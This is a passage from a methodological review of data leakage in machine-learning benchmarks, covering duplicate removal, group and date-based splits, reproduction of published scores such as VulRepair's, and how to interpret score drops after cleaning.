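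Barz and Denzler took new images from Tiny Images, the collection both benchmarks came from. They viewed each candidate beside its three nearest neighbours in the existing data and rejected duplicates. They followed the original labelling instructions for CIFAR-10. Nobody had published instructions for CIFAR-100, so they inferred its looser rules from the images, which include some drawings and cartoons. The new versions keep the original training sets, and each still has 10,000 test images. The inspection missed some duplicates. *Watertight Data Splits* reports 32 leaked test images in ciFAIR-100, in addition to those in ciFAIR-10.

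Replacing the removed examples requires similar data and a way to label it as the originals were labelled. If the new examples are harder than the removed ones would have been without leakage, that will also lower the score.

### When most of the data forms one group

When Lobandi and colleagues grouped their hardware photographs by chains of links, 76,558 product shots on white backgrounds ended up in one group. They then built each group around a central image and admitted only images whose hashes differed from the centre's by at most 6 bits, which reduced the largest group to 943 images. But two images in different groups can still be within 6 bits of each other, so the reported leakage rate of zero means only that no group has images on both sides of the split.

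A tighter threshold can also break the chains. In the cheese collection, the largest group had 617 members at 6 bits but only 131 at 2 bits, the same as with exact duplicates alone. Leis and Ma chose 2 bits because they found that most of the extra pairs at 4 bits were not close copies.

The problem can grow with the dataset. In *Critical Mass*, Oga, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined a rule for dividing the data in benchmarks for identifying molecules from mass spectra, which measure the masses of their fragments. The rule links two molecules if the distance between their structures, roughly the number of chemical bonds that would have to change to turn one into the other, is below 10. Researchers had adopted it for a library of about 29,000 molecules. When Oga and colleagues applied it to 227,690 molecules, one group contained 95.5% of them. Since a group cannot be divided, at most 4.5%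 of the larger set was available for testing.

A randomly chosen molecule outside the large group was also heavier than one inside it 88.1% of the time. Ten changes can alter much of a small molecule but only a little of a big one, so small molecules are more likely to be within ten changes of another and therefore join the group. If a model scored low on the remaining molecules, the score would not show whether their size or their unfamiliarity was the cause.

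Lavertu and colleagues split oversized groups into communities, which are clusters with many links inside and few between them. They assign whole communities to the training or test side, then delete any training example still linked to a test example. This makes a balanced division possible but loses some data. In their experiment with 11,059 peptides, the training, validation and test sets combined contained about 8,870 on average, a loss of roughly a fifth.

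### Lost classes, a changed mix and wider error bars

Some classes consist almost entirely of copies. Malimg's Obfuscator.AD class has 142 images in a single near-duplicate group. When Larson and Leach reduced each group to one image, three Malimg classes, including Obfuscator.AD, and one MaleVis class had no test images left. Of the 1,238 cheese categories that had enough image files, only 998 had enough distinct photographs.

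Removing duplicates gives classes with few copies a larger share of the remaining data. In one of Larson and Leach's splits, the largest class in the MaleVis test set grew from 12.9% to 29.4%, and the largest in Malimg from 31.7% to 45.9%. This shift can lower a score even without any leakage. Suppose a model gets 80% of MaleVis's largest class right and 98% of everything else. Its overall accuracy would fall from 95.7% to 92.7% because of the new mix alone. Balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, would not change in this example. It can't account for classes that have disappeared from the test set, so researchers should compare the original and new scores on the classes that both splits contain.

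Removing test items also makes the score less certain. For accuracy p on n independent items, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n). At 90% accuracy, the margin is 1.9 points for 1,000 items and 2.9 points for 420, the number left after removing 58%. However, the formula overstates the original score's precision if it counts duplicates as independent items, since 40 copies of one item provide little more evidence than one.

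The choice of groups for the test set also adds uncertainty, which researchers can measure by repeating the split. Han and Zhou did this with ten more splits of the solar-cell data. In their grouped splits, a model's error varied with a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.08 percentage points, while its difference from a baseline model on the same split varied by only 0.02. A comparison between two models is therefore more reliable if both use the same split.

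### Dividing by source, project or date

After duplicates are removed, the benchmark still mostly measures how well the model does on new examples from the sources it learned from. Keeping all examples from a source on the same side of the split measures how well it does on new sources, and splitting by date measures how well it does on later examples. Scores usually fall further under these stricter splits, but the extra drop may reflect the harder task.

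For example, Han and Zhou trained thirteen models on five divisions of the solar-cell data. The table lists the lowest average error that any model achieved, in percentage points of efficiency.

| Division | Test cells that still overlap with training | Lowest error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 56.9% have a duplicate there, 95.8% share a publication | 1.973 |
| Duplicates kept together | 74.9% share a publication | 2.396 |
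| Publications kept together | 93.0% share an institution | 2.832 |
| Institutions kept together | None share a duplicate, publication or institution | 2.912 |
| By date: training up to 2016, test from 2018 | 74.1% share an institution | 3.192 |

Separating publications raised the error about as much as separating duplicates had. The later cells in the date-based test were also more efficient, averaging 13.59% compared with 10.54% in training. The models therefore had to predict values unlike most of those in training, even though many test cells came from institutions that also appeared in the training data.

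The effect of dividing data by source varies greatly between datasets. Ghosh and colleagues trained twelve types of network on the cervical cells in SIPaKMeD, dividing the data by cell in one experiment and by microscope field in another. Average accuracy fell from 97.14% with the first division to 96.18% with the second. On CRIC, where they used six types of network and kept slides together, it fell from 90.48% to 78.40%. In SIPaKMeD, also keeping together fields that contained near-duplicate images changed the score by only 0.03 points, so a search for near-duplicates would have missed nearly all of the problem.

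Splitting by field also leaves fewer fields to train on, which could itself lower accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues tested this on SIPaKMeD by training networks on the same number of cells and fields, with and without siblings of the test cells. Including siblings raised accuracy by 1.73 points overall and by 1.68 points for test cells that shared no pixels with a training image. Increasing the number of fields by 43% without adding siblings had no measurable effect. The researchers did not run this experiment on CRIC, where the 12-point fall could also have other causes.

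Similar code within a software project can help a model find security flaws there. In *JavaVulBench*, Szolnoki and Antal (2026) provide about 30,600 Java methods, which are short units of code, and five ways of dividing them into training and test sets. They measure performance by F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the vulnerable methods and raises few false alarms. The UniXcoder model scored 0.446 with a random division and 0.298 when no project appeared in both sets. It scored 0.171 when trained on flaws published before 2023 and tested on those published from July 2023 onwards.

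The benchmark's deduplicated split, which uses a Jaccard threshold of 0.8, is currently equivalent to its random split. Copies above that threshold therefore cannot explain UniXcoder's fall to 0.298, although less similar copies might contribute. CodeBERT's F1 fell from 0.422 to zero on unfamiliar projects because it labelled every method safe at the standard cut-off. A different cut-off could have given it a higher F1.

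The project-based score may be too pessimistic for a team that checks new code in projects included in the training data, while the random-split score is too optimistic for a team that scans unfamiliar projects. Lavertu and colleagues suggest setting a similarity threshold on a similar principle, so that test items differ from the training data about as much as the cases the model will be used on.

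Dividing data by date can mix the effect of leakage with real change in the data. Larson and Leach divided the MOTIF malware collection by when each program first appeared. Only 2.3% of test images had a near-duplicate in training, compared with about 18% under random divisions with the same number of examples per malware family. Accuracy was 20.6% with the date-based division and 45.4% with the random ones. The test programs were also newer, so the 25-point difference combines the loss of near-duplicates with changes in the malware itself.

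## Reproducing the published score before measuring the drop

It is tempting to subtract the clean score from the published one, since the original paper already gives that figure. But the original researchers used their own software and settings, and sometimes a different way of scoring, so the gap has two parts:

published − clean = (published − reproduced) + (reproduced − clean)

The drop is the difference between the reproduced score on the original split and the score on the new split. The published score can be higher or lower than the reproduced one, so comparing the new score directly with the published score can make the drop look larger or smaller than it is.

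Comparing a clean-split score with the published score instead of a reproduced baseline can make a drop look like a gain. The published accuracy on Virus-MNIST, one of the malware benchmarks that Larson and Leach audited, is roughly 80%. Their own network, a ResNet-50, reached 92.30% on a random split and 87.05% on a clean one. Removing the duplicates lowered their accuracy by 5.25 points, but the clean score was still about 7 points above the published one because they had trained a better classifier than the original researchers. They also worried that a drop measured with a poorly trained model would not apply to published results, but on Malimg and Dumpware10, two other benchmarks in the audit, their baselines were about 1.5 points above the published figures.

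### The VulRepair benchmark

VulRepair, which Fu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the code-repair model whose accuracy fell from 44% to 13% or 9%. It takes a C or C++ function, with the vulnerable lines marked and the type of flaw tagged, and writes replacement code. It proposes 50 fixes, and the benchmark counts a success if any of them is identical to the reference fix.

The dataset merges Big-Vul and CVEfixes. The creators of both crawled public records of security flaws and followed the links to the code changes that fixed them. Big-Vul covers 2002 to 2019 and CVEfixes 1999 to 2021, so many fixes are in both. Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-LLM Collaboration + Data-Centric Innovation = 2x Better Vulnerability Repair*, found that about 60% of the pairs of vulnerable and fixed code were duplicates. They suspect that Fu and colleagues assumed the two collections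 did not overlap. A random split then put copies of the same pairs in both the training and test sets.

Merging may not be the only source of copies. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) compared code pairs within each of seven vulnerability datasets after deleting all spaces and line breaks. CVEfixes had the highest duplication rate, at 54%.

Yadav and Wilson at first accepted the published results. They became suspicious when they read individual repairs and found that some required information available only in the repaired code. The merged dataset has 6,776 training rows and 1,706 test rows. After they removed repeats within each set, 5,183 training examples and 1,615 test examples remained. Of those test examples, 796 (49%) were also in the training set.

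The dataset had already earned an Association for Computing Machinery badge for reusable research materials, which requires an independent audit. A reviewer who reran the code on the original split would have got a score close to the published one, because the rerun would have had the same leak. Reproducing the score confirms that the software works as described, but it can't show that the score fairly measures the model's ability.

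### Six training runs for each score

Yadav and Wilson retrained VulRepair, CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder six times each with different random seeds and averaged the results. The table lists the scores that Fu and colleagues published for VulRepair and CodeBERT, and those that Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2023) published for GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder in *Pre-trained Model-based Automated Software Vulnerability Repair*.

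| Model | Published | Reproduced, average | Reproduced, lowest and highest run | Clean, copies deleted from training | Clean, copies deleted from test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VulRepair | 44% | 40.42% | 35.1% to 43.5% | 8.91% | 13.17% |
| CodeBERT | 31% | 33.20% | 23.3% to 39.9% | 5.58% | 8.83% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 37.98% | 38.51% | 35.8% to 42.4% | 5.31% | 9.22% |
| UniXcoder | 40.62% | 40.96% | 35.0% to 44.7% | 4.82% | 9.10% |

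Deleting the copies from training lowers VulRepair's score by 31.5 points. Subtracting the clean score from the published 44%, rather than from the reproduced score, would have given a drop of 35.1 points. For CodeBERT, using the published score would have understated the drop by 2.2 points.

Scores vary widely between seeds. CodeBERT's best run on the original split repaired 1.7 times as many functions as its worst, with the same code and data. None of the six VulRepair runs reached 44%, but the best came within about half a point, so the published figure could come from a lucky seed. If Yadav and Wilson had trained VulRepair only once on each version of the data, they could have measured a drop between 24.6 and 36.9 points. With six runs on each version, seed variation leaves a 95% margin of roughly 4 points either way on the measured drop.

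The threshold for calling a score reproduced is partly a matter of convention. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) calls a result reproducible if it deviates from the reported one by less than 1%, weakly reproducible between 1% and 5%, and not reproducible above that. VulRepair fails by this rule, since its reproduced score of 40.42 is 8% below the published 44. CodeBERT's 33.20% fails against the published 31% but passes against the 32.94% that Zhang, Fang and colleagues reported for the same model. Both published figures are well within the range of the six CodeBERT runs. For models that vary this much, it makes more sense to check whether the published score falls within the range of the reproduced ones.

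### Why the two clean scores differ

Yadav and Wilson attribute the difference between 8.91% and 13.17% to the amount of training data. Deleting the copies from the training set left 4,387 functions for training, while deleting them from the test set left 5,183. They predicted this result before running the experiment.

But the models were also tested on different functions. The first test set has all 1,615 distinct functions, and the second has only the 819 that had no copy in the training data. If the other 796 are harder to repair, that alone would lower the first score. Suppose the additional training data made no difference. VulRepair would then repair 13.17% of the 819 functions, or about 108, with or without that data. It repaired about 144 functions in the first test, so in that case it would have repaired only 36 of the other 796, or 4.5%.

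Training size probably matters too, but it would have to matter a lot to explain the whole difference. The larger training set has 18% more functions, while the scores are 48% higher for VulRepair and 89% higher for UniXcoder. Scoring the models trained on 4,387 functions separately on the 819 and the 796 would show how much of the difference comes from the test set.

Both clean scores may still be too high, because Yadav and Wilson removed only exact copies. At first, they counted two examples as copies only if every character matched, including the tag for the type of flaw. When they ignored the tag, the number of copies shared by the training and test sets rose from 796 to 923. VulRepair's scores fell further, to 7.14% when they deleted the copies from the training set and 10.27% when they deleted them from the test set. Part of this further drop may come from the smaller training sets.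 The search would still have missed a copied function with a renamed variable or an extra space. Yadav and Wilson also found 1,319 more duplicates in the training set of another group's bug-fix collection when they ignored the markers around the faulty lines.

### Better scores on clean data

These models can score higher than their low clean scores. Yadav and Wilson took a general collection of about 545,000 bug fixes, removed some 6,400 duplicates, and trained the models on the rest before fine-tuning them on the repair data. For the repair data, they used the version with 4,918 training and 672 test functions, from which they had removed copies regardless of tag.

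| Model | Repair data only | Bug fixes first, then repair data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VulRepair | 10.27% | 18.67% |
| CodeBERT | 5.38% | 24.55% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 6.25% | 25.42% |
| UniXcoder | 6.18% | 26.07% |

Yadav and Wilson conclude that earlier studies overestimated the models, but also that those studies used far too little data to show what such models could do. The gain depends on the bug fixes containing no test functions, which is a separate requirement from containing no repeats. Yadav and Wilson found that 511 of the 1,090 test functions in a later repair benchmark by other researchers also appeared in the bug fixes used for pretraining.

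Mastropaolo and colleagues got a similar gain in *How the Training Procedure Impacts the Performance of Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Patching* (2024), where they also trained VulRepair's underlying model on bug fixes first. With one candidate fix per function, accuracy rose from 3.34% to 12.28%. Yadav and Wilson's version of VulRepair reached 13.5% with one candidate, although on a smaller test set.

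### Clean scores with and without a reproduction

Mastropaolo and colleagues also measured the effect of the duplicates, but without retraining VulRepair on the original split. They deleted 674 training examples that were identical to a test example and 322 that were identical to a validation example. They left the matching test examples in place so that they could compare their results with the original paper's. Then they set their clean scores beside the published ones:

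| Candidate fixes allowed | Published | Clean | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 3.34% | 26.7 points |
| 3 | 38% | 5.72% | 32.3 points |
| 5 | 41% | 6.54% | 34.5 points |
| 10 | 42% | 6.90% | 35.1 points |

In each row, they compared scores that allow the same number of candidates. Comparing the clean score for one candidate with the well-known 44%, which allows 50, would have added 14 points to the gap.

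Mastropaolo and colleagues attribute the whole gap to the duplicates, but they didn't rerun the original split, so the gap also includes any effect of their training setup. This barely weakens the main conclusion, because a gap of 27 to 35 points is much larger than the differences other groups found between published and reproduced scores. A 4-point gap measured the same way would have meant almost nothing. Their clean score also still includes 259 test examples that, according to Yadav and Wilson, had a copy in the training set with a different tag.

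Zhou and colleagues trained VulRepair from scratch on the original split, using the code that Fu and colleagues had released, and came within 0.2 points of the published score. They then removed the duplicates, which reduced the dataset from 8,482 pairs to 5,800, and trained the model again. Accuracy fell from 44.2% to 10.2%.

Zhou and colleagues state that they score only the first candidate, but their 44.2% matches the published score for 50 candidates, not the 30% for one. If they had used 50 candidates for the 44.2% and one for the later 10.2%, the drop would be too large. However, 10.2% is close to Yadav and Wilson's 8.91% for 50 candidates and about three times Mastropaolo and colleagues' 3.34% for one, so Zhou and colleagues probably used 50 both times.

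### Putting the leak back

Sometimes researchers can't rerun the original procedure because nobody outside the original group knows exactly what it was. If they rebuild the method from its description and it scores far below the published figure, they may suspect leakage, but the original researchers can reply that the rebuilt version is just worse. One way to test this is to add the suspected leak to the rebuilt version and see whether it then reaches the published score.

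*Critical analysis on the reproducibility of visual quality assessment using deep features* (Götz-Hahn, Hosu and Saupe, 2022) did this for five papers, published between 2018 and 2020, on predicting how good images or videos look to people. The scores are rank correlations with human ratings, where 1 means the model ranks the images or videos in the same order as the raters. All five methods fine-tune a pretrained network on images or video frames, then train a second model on the features the network computes. If the fine-tuning includes test images, information about their ratings enters the features, even if the researchers split the data correctly for the second model.

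| Method | Dataset | Published | Rebuilt without the leak | Rebuilt with the leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepBIQ | LIVE-in-the-wild | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| DeepBIQ | TID2013 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| CNN-SVR | KoNViD-1k | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| CNN-LSTM | KoNViD-1k | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| MultiGAP-NRIQA | KADID-10k | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| DeepRN | KonIQ-10k | 0.92 | – | 0.89 |

DeepBIQ had no public code, and its paper left out settings such as the learning rate. Without the leaky run, a critic could have blamed the low scores on wrong guesses about these settings. The leaky run showed that the rebuilt version could reach the published scores. However, the two runs also differed in when training stopped. In the correct run, it stopped once the score on a validation set stopped improving. The leaky run had no validation set and continued for 4,900 steps, until the network classified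 all its training images correctly. The difference between 0.76 and 0.90 therefore includes some effect of longer training, though without the leak such overfitting would be more likely to lower a test score than raise it.

Reproducing the published results of the two video methods required two data leaks. An earlier version of the public code for CNN-SVR had put frames from the same video into both the training and validation sets, so the validation score could not reveal overfitting. Götz-Hahn and colleagues suspected that the final test had also included videos used for fine-tuning. Either leak alone brought the correlation to at most 0.73, but both together brought it to the published 0.85, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would have wrongly ruled out both.

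MultiGAP-NRIQA was retested with its original code on two datasets. KADID-10k contains 81 original images, each in 125 degraded versions. The code reproduced the published score of 0.97 when the versions were split at random, but gave 0.81 when all versions of an original were kept on the same side of the split. KonIQ-10k served as a control because it consists of separate photographs, which can be split at random without this leak. The code reproduced the published score on that dataset too.

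DeepRN, which Saupe co-wrote, is the exception. Its first author told the group that the network had been fine-tuned on the whole dataset. With this leak, the rebuilt model finished training at 0.89, short of the published 0.92. Even on its own training images, its correlation peaked at 0.92. Götz-Hahn and colleagues are certain that the published result is wrong but can't explain it.

If the test reproduces the published score, it shows that the leak is enough to produce that score. It doesn't prove that the original researchers made that mistake, since another leak could give the same score. The case is stronger when there is separate evidence of the error, such as the old code for CNN-SVR. The DeepBIQ paper never states that the fine-tuning and the final test used the same split, so the leak is possible but not established.

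### A score that leaves out one class

A reproduction can also seem to fail when the two groups have measured different things. MaleVis is a benchmark of 25 malware families and a class of legitimate programs called Other. Its creators published an accuracy of 97.48%. Larson and Leach trained a ResNet-50 on the published training set, and it scored 87.66% on all 5,126 images of the published test set. The gap of about 10 points looks like a failed reproduction or an inflated published score.

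The published figure leaves out the class Other. On the 3,644 malware images alone, the same trained model scored 97.10%, or 97.26% when it could choose only among the 25 families. Nearly all of the gap came from the 1,482 legitimate programs, of which the model classified 64.5% correctly. These programs make up 29% of the test images but only 4% of the training images.

The agreement between the published and reproduced scores shows that Larson and Leach's training setup is comparable with the original one, even though the original researchers used a different network, DenseNet-121. However, 97% is not a clean score, because half of the MaleVis test images have a near-duplicate in the training set and both figures include them. Larson and Leach report a drop of 6.12 points for MaleVis, from 96.40% on a random split to 90.28% on a clean one, with the Other class included in both.

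### When the original code, data or model is unavailable

Many published systems can't be rerun. Kaniewski and colleagues looked for systems that detect security flaws by giving a language model relevant reference material along with the code. Of 31 studies, 12 had released their code or equivalent materials, and only 6 had released enough to run the system. Two of these 6 had reported results only for proprietary models, which left 4 to reproduce. Nearly all the results for Llama-VD came within 1% of the reported values, but one result for SVD-Bench was off by 58%.

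A third system, LLM4Vuln, relies on the proprietary model GPT-4.1 to summarize code and judge answers. Kaniewski and colleagues replaced it with open models, and their results differed from the reported ones by more than 5%. They do not treat this as evidence against the original results, because they had changed the system. Similarly, researchers who replace part of a method before testing it on a clean split can measure a drop only by also running the altered method on the original split, and the drop applies only to the altered method.

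When the data are public but the code is not, researchers can still count the leaked test items. They can then tell that the published score could be inflated, but not by how much, since models differ in how much they benefit from leaked items. If the original group has released its trained model or its individual predictions, others can score the leaked and clean items separately without retraining.

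When the original split is missing, researchers can only estimate the leakage. Malimg has no official split, so Larson and Leach made random 80/20 splits like those in the literature and found that about 33% of test images had a near-duplicate in the training set. This is a good estimate for a typical paper that split Malimg at random, but the rate in any particular paper remains unknown.

Even when there is nothing to rerun, published comparisons sometimes reveal signs of a faulty evaluation. The MultiGAP-NRIQA paper reported a correlation of 0.95 on TID2013 for HOSA, an older method whose developers had reported 0.73. Götz-Hahn and colleagues took this as a sign of an error in the evaluation. A leaky split can raise the scores of every method tested on it, so the split is worth checking when old methods score much higher in a new paper than in their original papers.

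## What a drop in score shows by itself

A score on a partly leaked test set combines two scores, one on the leaked items and one on the clean items. Suppose a share p of the test items is leaked, and a model scores L on those items and C on the clean ones. Its score on the whole test set is

S = p · L + (1 − p) · C

If researchers delete the leaked items and score the same model again, it gets C. The drop is therefore

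S − C = p · (L − C)

Since L can't exceed 100%, the drop can't exceed p · (1 − C). For example, if 10% of the test items are leaked and a model's clean score is 80%, the drop is at most 2 points. This limit applies only to accuracy and other scores that are averages over test items, and only if the model stays the same, because retraining can also change its score on the clean items.

The identity also limits how far an untested published score could fall. The clean score is lowest, at (S − p)/(1 − p), if the model got every leaked item right. The highest accuracy that Larson and Leach list for RVL-CDIP, the benchmark of scanned pages, is 98.8%, for the model LayoutLLM. Since 35.2% of the test pages leaked, its accuracy on the other pages must be at least 98.1%, so deleting the leaked pages could lower its score by at most 0.7 points.

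However, a small drop doesn't imply a small inflation. Let L₀ be the score the model would have got on the leaked items if their copies had been missing from its training data. If the copies don't affect its answers on the clean items, the inflation is p · (L − L₀), and

drop = inflation + p · (L₀ − C)

The last term measures how much easier the leaked items are than the clean ones for a model that has seen neither. The drop overstates the inflation if the leaked items are easier and understates it if they are harder. In an extreme case, LayoutLLM might have got only half of the leaked pages right if their counterparts had not been in its training data. The inflation would then be about 17 points, although the drop could still be no more than 0.7.

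### VulRepair's score on the leaked functions

When researchers know the original and clean scores, they can use the identity to estimate the score on the leaked items. In Yadav and Wilson's study of VulRepair, 796 of the 1,615 distinct test functions had a copy in the training data, so p is 49.3%. The reproduced score was 40.42%, and the clean score was 13.17% when they deleted the copies from the test set. This gives

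L = C + (S − C)/p = 13.17% + 27.25%/0.493 ≈ 68%

By this estimate, the model repaired about two-thirds of the leaked functions and about one in eight of the clean ones. The same calculation for the other three models gives similar results:

| Model | Clean score | Drop | Largest possible drop | Estimated score on leaked functions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VulRepair | 13.17% | 27.3 points | 42.8 points | 68% |
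| CodeBERT | 8.83% | 24.4 points | 44.9 points | 58% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 9.22% | 29.3 points | 44.7 points | 69% |
| UniXcoder | 9.10% | 31.9 points | 44.8 points | 74% |

The estimates depend on two assumptions. One is that the original VulRepair would get the same score on the clean functions as the model that Yadav and Wilson retrained after removing 1,593 repeated rows from the training set. Removing those rows takes away no distinct function but changes how often the model sees each one. An error in C, the score on the clean functions, shifts the estimate of L, the score on the leaked ones, by about the same amount in the opposite direction. For instance, if the original VulRepair would have repaired only 10% of the clean functions, its score on the leaked ones would be 72%.

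The other assumption is that the leaked share of distinct functions equals the leaked share of test rows. The reproduced score comes from 1,706 rows, 91 of which repeat other test rows. The estimate falls to 66% if all 91 repeat leaked functions (p = 52%) and rises to 72% if they all repeat clean ones (p = 47%). VulRepair's clean score ranged from 9.65% to 15.75% over six runs with different random seeds, and seed variation in the two averages adds a margin of roughly 7 points either way to the 68%. These uncertainties are far too small to explain the gap between 68% and 13%.

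The gap still doesn't measure inflation, because the leaked functions may be harder or easier than the others. Comparing Yadav and Wilson's two clean scores suggests that VulRepair would have repaired only 4.5% of the leaked functions without their copies, if the size of the training set made no difference. In that case, the inflation would be 31.5 points, about 4 points more than the 27.3-point drop.

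### Other causes of a drop

Several other things can change between the original score and the clean score. Some of them depend on how researchers repair the benchmark.

| Cause | When it arises | Effect on the drop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer training examples | Researchers delete copies from training or divide the data again | Usually increases it |
| Harder or easier test items | They delete or replace test items, or divide the data again | Increases it if the new test is harder, reduces it if easier |
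| Changed class mix | They delete or replace test items, or divide the data again | Increases it if difficult classes gain share, reduces it if easy ones do |
| Label errors | Any repair | Increase it if errors are more common in the new test set, reduce it if cleaning removes them |
| Seed noise | They retrain the model | Increases or reduces it at random, less so with more runs |
| Settings tuned to the old split | They retrain the model with the old settings | Usually increases it |

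Training on fewer examples can lower a score by several points. In *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, Hua and Zhou (2026) trained networks to tell cancer from normal tissue in microscope images. They divided the images into groups, recoloured each group to imitate a different laboratory's stain, and tested on one group after training on the others. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random cancer image higher than a random normal one (50% is chance). A standard network scored 90.6% with eight groups, 89.4% with five and 86.0% with three. It trained on seven-eighths of the images when there were eight groups, but only two-thirds when there were three. The test groups also changed, so Hua and Zhou don't treat this as a controlled comparison.

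Models that have never trained on a benchmark offer a rough check on whether its clean items are harder. Larson and Leach tested ten such classifiers on RVL-CDIP, having them choose from a list of category names. When the leaked pages were deleted, six classifiers' scores changed by −0.6 to +1.4 points. The scores of the other four, all large language models that read the page's text, changed by −2.6 to +0.3 points. Larson and Leach conclude that the remaining pages are no harder in themselves. That seems broadly right, but these classifiers labeled only 44% to 72% of the full test set correctly, and they may get different pages wrong than the trained models do.

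Deleting the leaked pages also changes RVL-CDIP's mix of categories. The original test set has 16 categories of nearly equal size, but the leaked share ranges from 2% of file folders to 82% of specifications. Afterward, specifications make up 1.7% of the test set instead of 6.2%, while letters grow from 6.2% to 8.4%. Since 31% of the letters in the whole collection have wrong labels, compared with 3% of the specifications, a larger share of the remaining test pages is mislabeled.

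A changed mix of security flaw types can't explain much of VulRepair's drop, because its scores also fell within individual types. Yadav and Wilson report results for ten especially dangerous types. On the four of these that are most common in the test set, the model scored between 30% and 51% on the original data and between 3.5% and 13% after the copies were removed from the test set.

Settings tuned to the old split are harder to check. In *From benchmark to user*, Char, Sayed and colleagues (2026) audited a detector that marks six conditions, such as caries and ulcers, in photographs of mouths. The developers had kept the version with the best validation score, which led the next best by 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1. But 17.1% of the validation images had a near-duplicate in training, and removing those images lowered the chosen version's score by 0.0047, about four times its lead. Another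 version might have scored best on clean validation data, but nobody can check because the developers didn't keep the others. A method retrained on a clean split with settings chosen on the old one may score lower than it would with new settings, which would make the drop too large.

### When cleaning raises the score

Leakage raises a score only if the training copy has the same label as the test copy. If the labels differ, a model that has memorized the training label will get the test item wrong.

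Hua and Zhou found such copies in their oral-cancer collection. Of its 1,224 images, 28 form 14 identical pairs, with one copy labelled normal and the other cancer. Eight consecutively numbered normal images are the same as eight consecutively numbered cancer images. Hua and Zhou think someone copied images from one slide into both folders when assembling the archive. The collection also contained near-duplicates with consistent labels, but all the duplicate groups together made up only 5.3% of it.

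Hua and Zhou removed the 28 images, kept one copy of each remaining exact duplicate, and kept groups of near-duplicates together when they split the data again. The standard network's AUROC rose from 89.4% to 90.9%, and their own method's rose from 90.6% to 92.1%. They attribute the rise to removing the contradictory labels, which they think outweighed any loss from keeping near-duplicates together.

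By a rough calculation, 28 images could have this much effect. The collection has 290 normal images and 934 cancer images, and each class contains 14 of the contradictory copies. If these copies actually show cancer, the network will score the 14 labelled normal like any other cancer image. A random cancer image will then outrank one of them about half the time, instead of 91% of the time. Because these 14 make up 4.8% of the normal images, this would lower AUROC by about 2 points. If the copies actually show normal tissue, the wrong labels affect only 1.5% of the cancer images and would lower AUROC by about 0.6 points.

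The rise of 1.5 points lies between these figures, but it may be partly noise. On the cleaned data, the standard network's AUROC had a standard deviation of 5.7 points across runs. Balanced accuracy hardly changed for that network and fell slightly for Hua and Zhou's own method, from 82.4% to 81.8%. Hua and Zhou also changed the labels and the grouping at the same time, so they didn't measure the two effects separately.

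Without any cleaning or retraining, the oral-health detector did worse on leaked images than on clean ones. Char and colleagues found that 259 of its 1,500 test images were leaked, meaning they had a near-duplicate in the training set. They measured mean average precision, which combines how many of the labelled findings the detector marks with how many of its marks are correct, and averages this over the six conditions. The detector scored 0.660 on the leaked images and 0.772 on the others. It scored 0.771 on the full test set, so deleting the leaked images raised the score by 0.001, with a 95% interval from −0.012 to +0.014.

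These figures also show why the identity requires a score that averages over items. Weighting 0.660 and 0.772 by the number of images would give 0.753, not 0.771. Average precision depends on how the detector ranks all its marks for a condition across the test set, and every condition then counts equally, however rare. For example, only three of the labelled ulcers are in the leaked images.

Inconsistent labels are a likely reason the leaked images didn't help. Only 57 of the 259 pairs had identical labels on both copies. The AI agent that ran the audit for Char and colleagues compared the two photographs in 24 pairs. The labels differed in 20 of these, usually because one copy lacked a whole condition. The detector scored 0.882 on the training copies against their own labels, so it had fitted them closely. The leaked images may also be harder, since they average 8.8 labelled findings each,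 compared with 6.0 for the others.

Char and colleagues looked for signs of memorization in the detector's mistakes. Training had included mirrored photographs but no upside-down ones. For 139 pairs, the detector could have seen the test photograph in the same orientation during training, and its marks agreed better with the training copy's labels than with the test image's own. This suggests that it had memorized some of the training labels. For the other 120 pairs, its marks agreed better with the test image's labels, and Char and colleagues can't explain why. They also chose this grouping after seeing some of the results.

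Larson, Nagy and colleagues (2026) reported in *Revising RVL-CDIP* that accuracy on the benchmark rose when they removed label errors and fell when they removed duplicates. The later audit by Larson and Leach measured both effects on 13 models. They found wrong or doubtful labels on 4,719 of the 40,000 test pages, corrected 1,166 of them and removed the rest. They did the same to the training data and retrained the models. The table gives the accuracy of four of these models before and after the label corrections. AlexNet reads the page image, RoBERTa reads the text, LayoutLMv3 reads both, and the fourth is a simple classifier based on word frequencies.

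| Model | Original labels, all pages | Original labels, clean pages | Drop | Corrected labels, all pages | Corrected labels, clean pages | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 89.3% | 85.8% | 3.5 | 92.8% | 90.4% | 2.4 |
| RoBERTa | 92.5% | 89.7% | 2.8 | 96.0% | 94.4% | 1.6 |
| LayoutLMv3 | 94.8% | 93.0% | 1.8 | 97.5% | 96.6% | 0.9 |
| Word frequencies | 88.9% | 84.7% | 4.2 | 93.4% | 90.3% | 3.1 |

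Larson and Leach deleted duplicates only from the test set and did not retrain the models for that step, so the identity applies exactly. Under the original labels, LayoutLMv3 got 98% of the leaked pages right and 93% of the clean ones. Correcting the labels makes the drop about a point smaller for all four models, partly because wrong or doubtful labels were more common on the clean pages (13.1%) than on the leaked ones (9.4%). Part of the original drop therefore came from label errors.

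Another version of the benchmark has corrected labels, no leaked test pages, and none of the identification codes that lawyers had stamped on the pages, which hint at a page's category. All 13 models scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher on this version than on the original benchmark. Anyone who compared only these two scores would see a gain and could miss the loss from removing duplicates.

Label errors don't always lower a score, because a model can learn to repeat them. On the 1,166 test pages with a corrected label, LayoutLMv3 trained on the original data predicted the old, wrong label 76% of the time. When Larson and Leach scored it against the corrected labels without retraining, its accuracy fell by 0.2 points.

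### Several repairs at once in PrimeVul

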